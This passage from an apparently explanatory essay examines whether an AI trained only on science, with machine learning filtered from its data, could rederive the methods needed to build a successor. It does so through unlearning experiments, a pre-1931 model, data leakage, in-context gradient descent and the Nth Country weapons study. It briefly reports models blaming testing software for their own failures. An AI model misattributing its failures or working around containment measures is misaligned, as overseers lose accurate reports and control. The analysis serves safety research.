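| Hungarian | Assign workers to jobs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
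| Average of all 20 | | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any of the three models. Difficulty, as rated by a programming site, mostly explains which ones were recovered. Of the 12 easier algorithms, 11 were recovered by at least one model, while none of the 6 hardest were. In 384 attempts, no model recovered the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which Yang had suggested for a first trial.

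Further attempts did not help with the hard cases. Without comments on their failures, the models' responses got shorter each round and sometimes attributed the failures to the testing software. Comments raised one model's average success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, or to 36.6% when a stronger model wrote them, but the number of algorithms it recovered stayed at 10.

Zhao and colleagues treat these rates as a rough upper limit on what the models can invent, because unlearning may leave traces of the algorithm behind. They support this with a simpler test that left the weights unchanged and only prevented models from writing the algorithm's name. The success rate fell by an average of 23 percentage points across four models, two of which had about 30 billion parameters, which indicates that much of the apparent problem-solving was recall.

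The rates could also be too low, because a model that has learned to avoid an algorithm in conversation may still avoid it when it is the right answer. Zhao and colleagues kept programming problems out of the unlearning data to limit this effect. Unlearning also sometimes damaged other abilities. After Gemma unlearned one algorithm for undoing a step in text compression, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 45.6%.

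None of the 20 was a learning algorithm, so the experiment gives little direct evidence about gradient descent or attention. It gives better evidence about what happens when filtering misses something. A single missed textbook page is a step-by-step hint, and with such hints two of the models recovered all 20 algorithms at least once and the third recovered 16.

### A model trained on text from before 1931

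A cleaner test would use a model that was never taught machine learning. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including scientific journals and patents. Calculus, least squares, maximum likelihood, Boltzmann's formula and Langevin's equation were all in print by then, but digital computers and machine learning did not exist. Text from this period therefore comes close to covering the general tools without the field a developer would want to withhold.

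Levine and colleagues showed Talkie some Python functions and asked it to write others, with 100 attempts at each problem. It did far worse than a model of the same design trained on the modern web. All of Talkie's correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models in the series did better, but the improvement was slow.

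This is weak evidence that models can't recover knowledge missing from their training data, partly because scanning errors made the old text hard to learn from. In a controlled test, training on conventionally scanned pages was 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised that to 70%. Talkie was also trained with little compute by current standards, about 2 × 10²² operations. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computation, but have not reported asking Talkie to invent a way of training a neural network.

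Text from after the cutoff also leaked in, despite a classifier meant to catch it. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and Levine and colleagues found that the larger model had also learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Modern models helped train the larger model for conversation, which created another route for later knowledge to enter. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks that tests historical models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. A date is a far simpler boundary than the limits of machine learning as a field, so a filter for machine learning should leak at least as much.

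In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model that summer, and estimated that they could collect enough old text to train one that matched the original ChatGPT. They do not appear to have released either model by early December. A historical model of that size would be a much better test of whether the general tools are enough.

### What neighbouring data teach

A model does not need to derive missing knowledge deliberately if it can learn some of it from the remaining training data. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured this by training small models on chess games in which nobody is ever in check. These models had therefore never seen an example of a player in check, who must get out of it at once. At the first check in a new game, they still ranked the move that was actually played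 above all other legal replies 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for models trained on all games.

Marosi and Antal also tested pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, one legal only in the first position and the other legal only in the second. The smallest model trained without checks preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs, and the largest did so in 78%. Fully trained models reached 93–97%. Chess also forbids moves that expose one's own king, and models still learn this rule from games without a check. In a related experiment, removing training on such moves eliminated 63% of what the rest of the data contributed to the missing skill.

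The result was very different for the text format chemists use for molecules, in which a digit marks where a ring of atoms closes. A model whose training never rewarded it for predicting these digits gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004 where it belonged. The digit is a convention, so the rest of the notation does little to teach a model to write it. Two training steps with the digits restored raised the probability to 0.36.

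Knowledge that a model cannot rebuild may therefore still be quick to add. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model after removing all but 3% of the documents on Rust, a programming language. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for an unfiltered model. Once its training included the documents again, it closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the Rust text the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level. In several domains, the model needed less data to regain a skill as it got better at everything else. If the same is true of machine learning, a science-only AI that is very good at statistics and programming will need very few papers to learn it.

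Chess models that had never learned a skill because it was filtered out of their training data needed 5 to 20 times as much data to learn it as models that had learned the skill and then lost it through unlearning.

### Inference from scattered facts

Models can also piece together a fact that no single document contains. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and named ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris without writing out any reasoning. Models made similar inferences in four other tasks, and GPT-4 performed better than GPT-3.5. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated facts.

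*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) covers a related kind of inference, from an observation to its most likely explanation. A model trained on descriptions of invented chatbots, but not on conversations with them, could recognise at least one from samples of its replies. In a much smaller setting, *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) shows that a network can fill in a missing entry of a logical rule, but only when its training includes later results that depend on that entry.

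Scientific text would contain many such clues about machine learning. A chip designer might explain that customers want to multiply enormous matrices and don't mind low precision. A power engineer might mention a building that uses as much electricity as a city to adjust the numbers in a single program. A chemist might complain that a fitted model with a million parameters did better than one with a thousand. None of these remarks explains how to train a network, and a filter would have little reason to remove them all. Together they suggest that somebody has found very large fitted models worth the money, so a model trying to rebuild machine learning could usefully start its search there.

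### Gradient descent inside a network

A transformer can also carry out something like gradient descent in its activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a single layer of simplified attention, without the softmax, can perform one step on a least-squares problem. The reaction-rate data are enough to see why. Starting from k = 0, one step of gradient descent gives:

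k = 2 × step size × Σ rate(i) × concentration(i)

The prediction at a new concentration is k times that concentration, or:

prediction = 2 × step size × Σ rate(i) × (concentration(i) × new concentration)

Attention without the softmax computes:

output = Σ value(i) × (key(i) × query)

The two formulas match if the keys are the measured concentrations, each value is a measured rate multiplied by twice the step size, and the query is the new concentration. With rates of 2.1 and 3.9 at concentrations 1 and 2, a step size of 0.1 and a new concentration of 3, both give 0.2 × (2.1 × 3 + 3.9 × 6) = 5.94.

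Von Oswald and colleagues found that small transformers trained on regression problems came to behave much as if they were running gradient descent on the examples in their input. Researchers disagree about whether large language models do the same with ordinary text. If they do, no data filter could prevent it, because the network acquires the procedure by learning to predict well, not from text that describes it.

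However, a system can carry out a procedure without being able to explain it, just as a person can catch a ball without being able to write down the equations for its motion. A science-only AI could use its attention layers to fit a line to measurements in its prompt and still be unable to describe how to train a network. This learning also ends with the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so it does not produce a successor.

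### The Nth Country Experiment

People have rebuilt secret technical knowledge from public science before. In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to test whether a country with ordinary scientific resources could design a nuclear weapon. It hired three young physicists with recent doctorates and no secret knowledge of bombs. They usually worked two at a time and could use only the open literature.

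The physicists considered a gun design too easy, so they chose a plutonium implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze the metal from all sides. When they needed an experiment, they described it in writing, and weapons specialists told them what the result would have been. After about two and a half years, they had a design that the laboratory judged credible.

The physicists' task was in one respect easier than rediscovering machine learning from nothing, because they already knew that atomic bombs worked. It was also public knowledge that implosion was one way to build them. A science-only AI would have a similar advantage, since its own existence shows that a machine can do science. Its developers could try to hide how it works, but they could hardly hide from it that such a machine is possible.

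The weapons specialists' answers also matter because they gave the physicists the results of experiments that the physicists could not run themselves. In machine learning, a computer can supply such results directly. A country with a bomb design still needs plutonium, which is difficult to make and comparatively easy to monitor. The nearest equivalent for a successor AI is the computing power to train it, which a developer could withhold even from a system that had worked out the method.

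### New mathematics in 2026

Zhao and colleagues' models failed to reinvent algorithms that have been in textbooks for decades, but they had at most 12 billion parameters. Much larger models have solved problems that no human had solved. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that, while they were working on the paper, frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and to a construction in which a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations develops a singularity in finite time. The Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed, had been open since 1939. Neither answer had been written down before, so the models could not have recalled it.

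Backpropagation follows from the chain rule and Lagrange multipliers in about a page. A system that can contribute to results like these should be able to derive it easily if someone poses the problem. Griewank needed only a colleague's challenge to arrive at the method, and a science-only AI that fits large physical models would face the same challenge in its work. The small models' failures are therefore poor evidence that a frontier system would fail.

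Other parts of machine learning are less like a mathematical problem. The Jacobian conjecture was a precise statement, and a counterexample settles it. The transformer's inventors had only a loose aim, to translate text well and quickly, and had to try designs to see what worked. The frontier models were also trained on web text about machine learning, programming and many other subjects. Nobody has trained a model of that strength on science alone, so it is uncertain whether such a model would be as inventive.

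Uzunoglu and colleagues offer a theory of which training data make discoveries more likely. It rests on a statistical idea that ecologists can use to estimate how many species remain unseen. If 20 out of 100 captured butterflies belong to species caught only once, the next butterfly has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, when many facts appear only once in a model's training data, a well-calibrated model should give more probability to statements it has never seen, some true and some false.

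They tested the theory by training models on chemical formulas and DNA sequences while varying the share of facts that appeared exactly once. A higher share led to more discoveries, counted as exact matches with results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. They did not test data filters, but a filter that catches 95% of the text on a subject would leave many facts that had appeared in 20 documents in only one. If the result also holds for filtered data, such a filter could leave a model with fewer facts about machine learning and make it more likely to guess at the rest.

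The theory also relates the number of discoveries a model makes to the number of errors. If a quarter of its plausible new statements are true, it makes three mistakes for every discovery. In chemistry, each mistake may waste weeks of laboratory work. But a science-only AI could test all four statements in an afternoon if each was about whether a small network trains better with a different step size.
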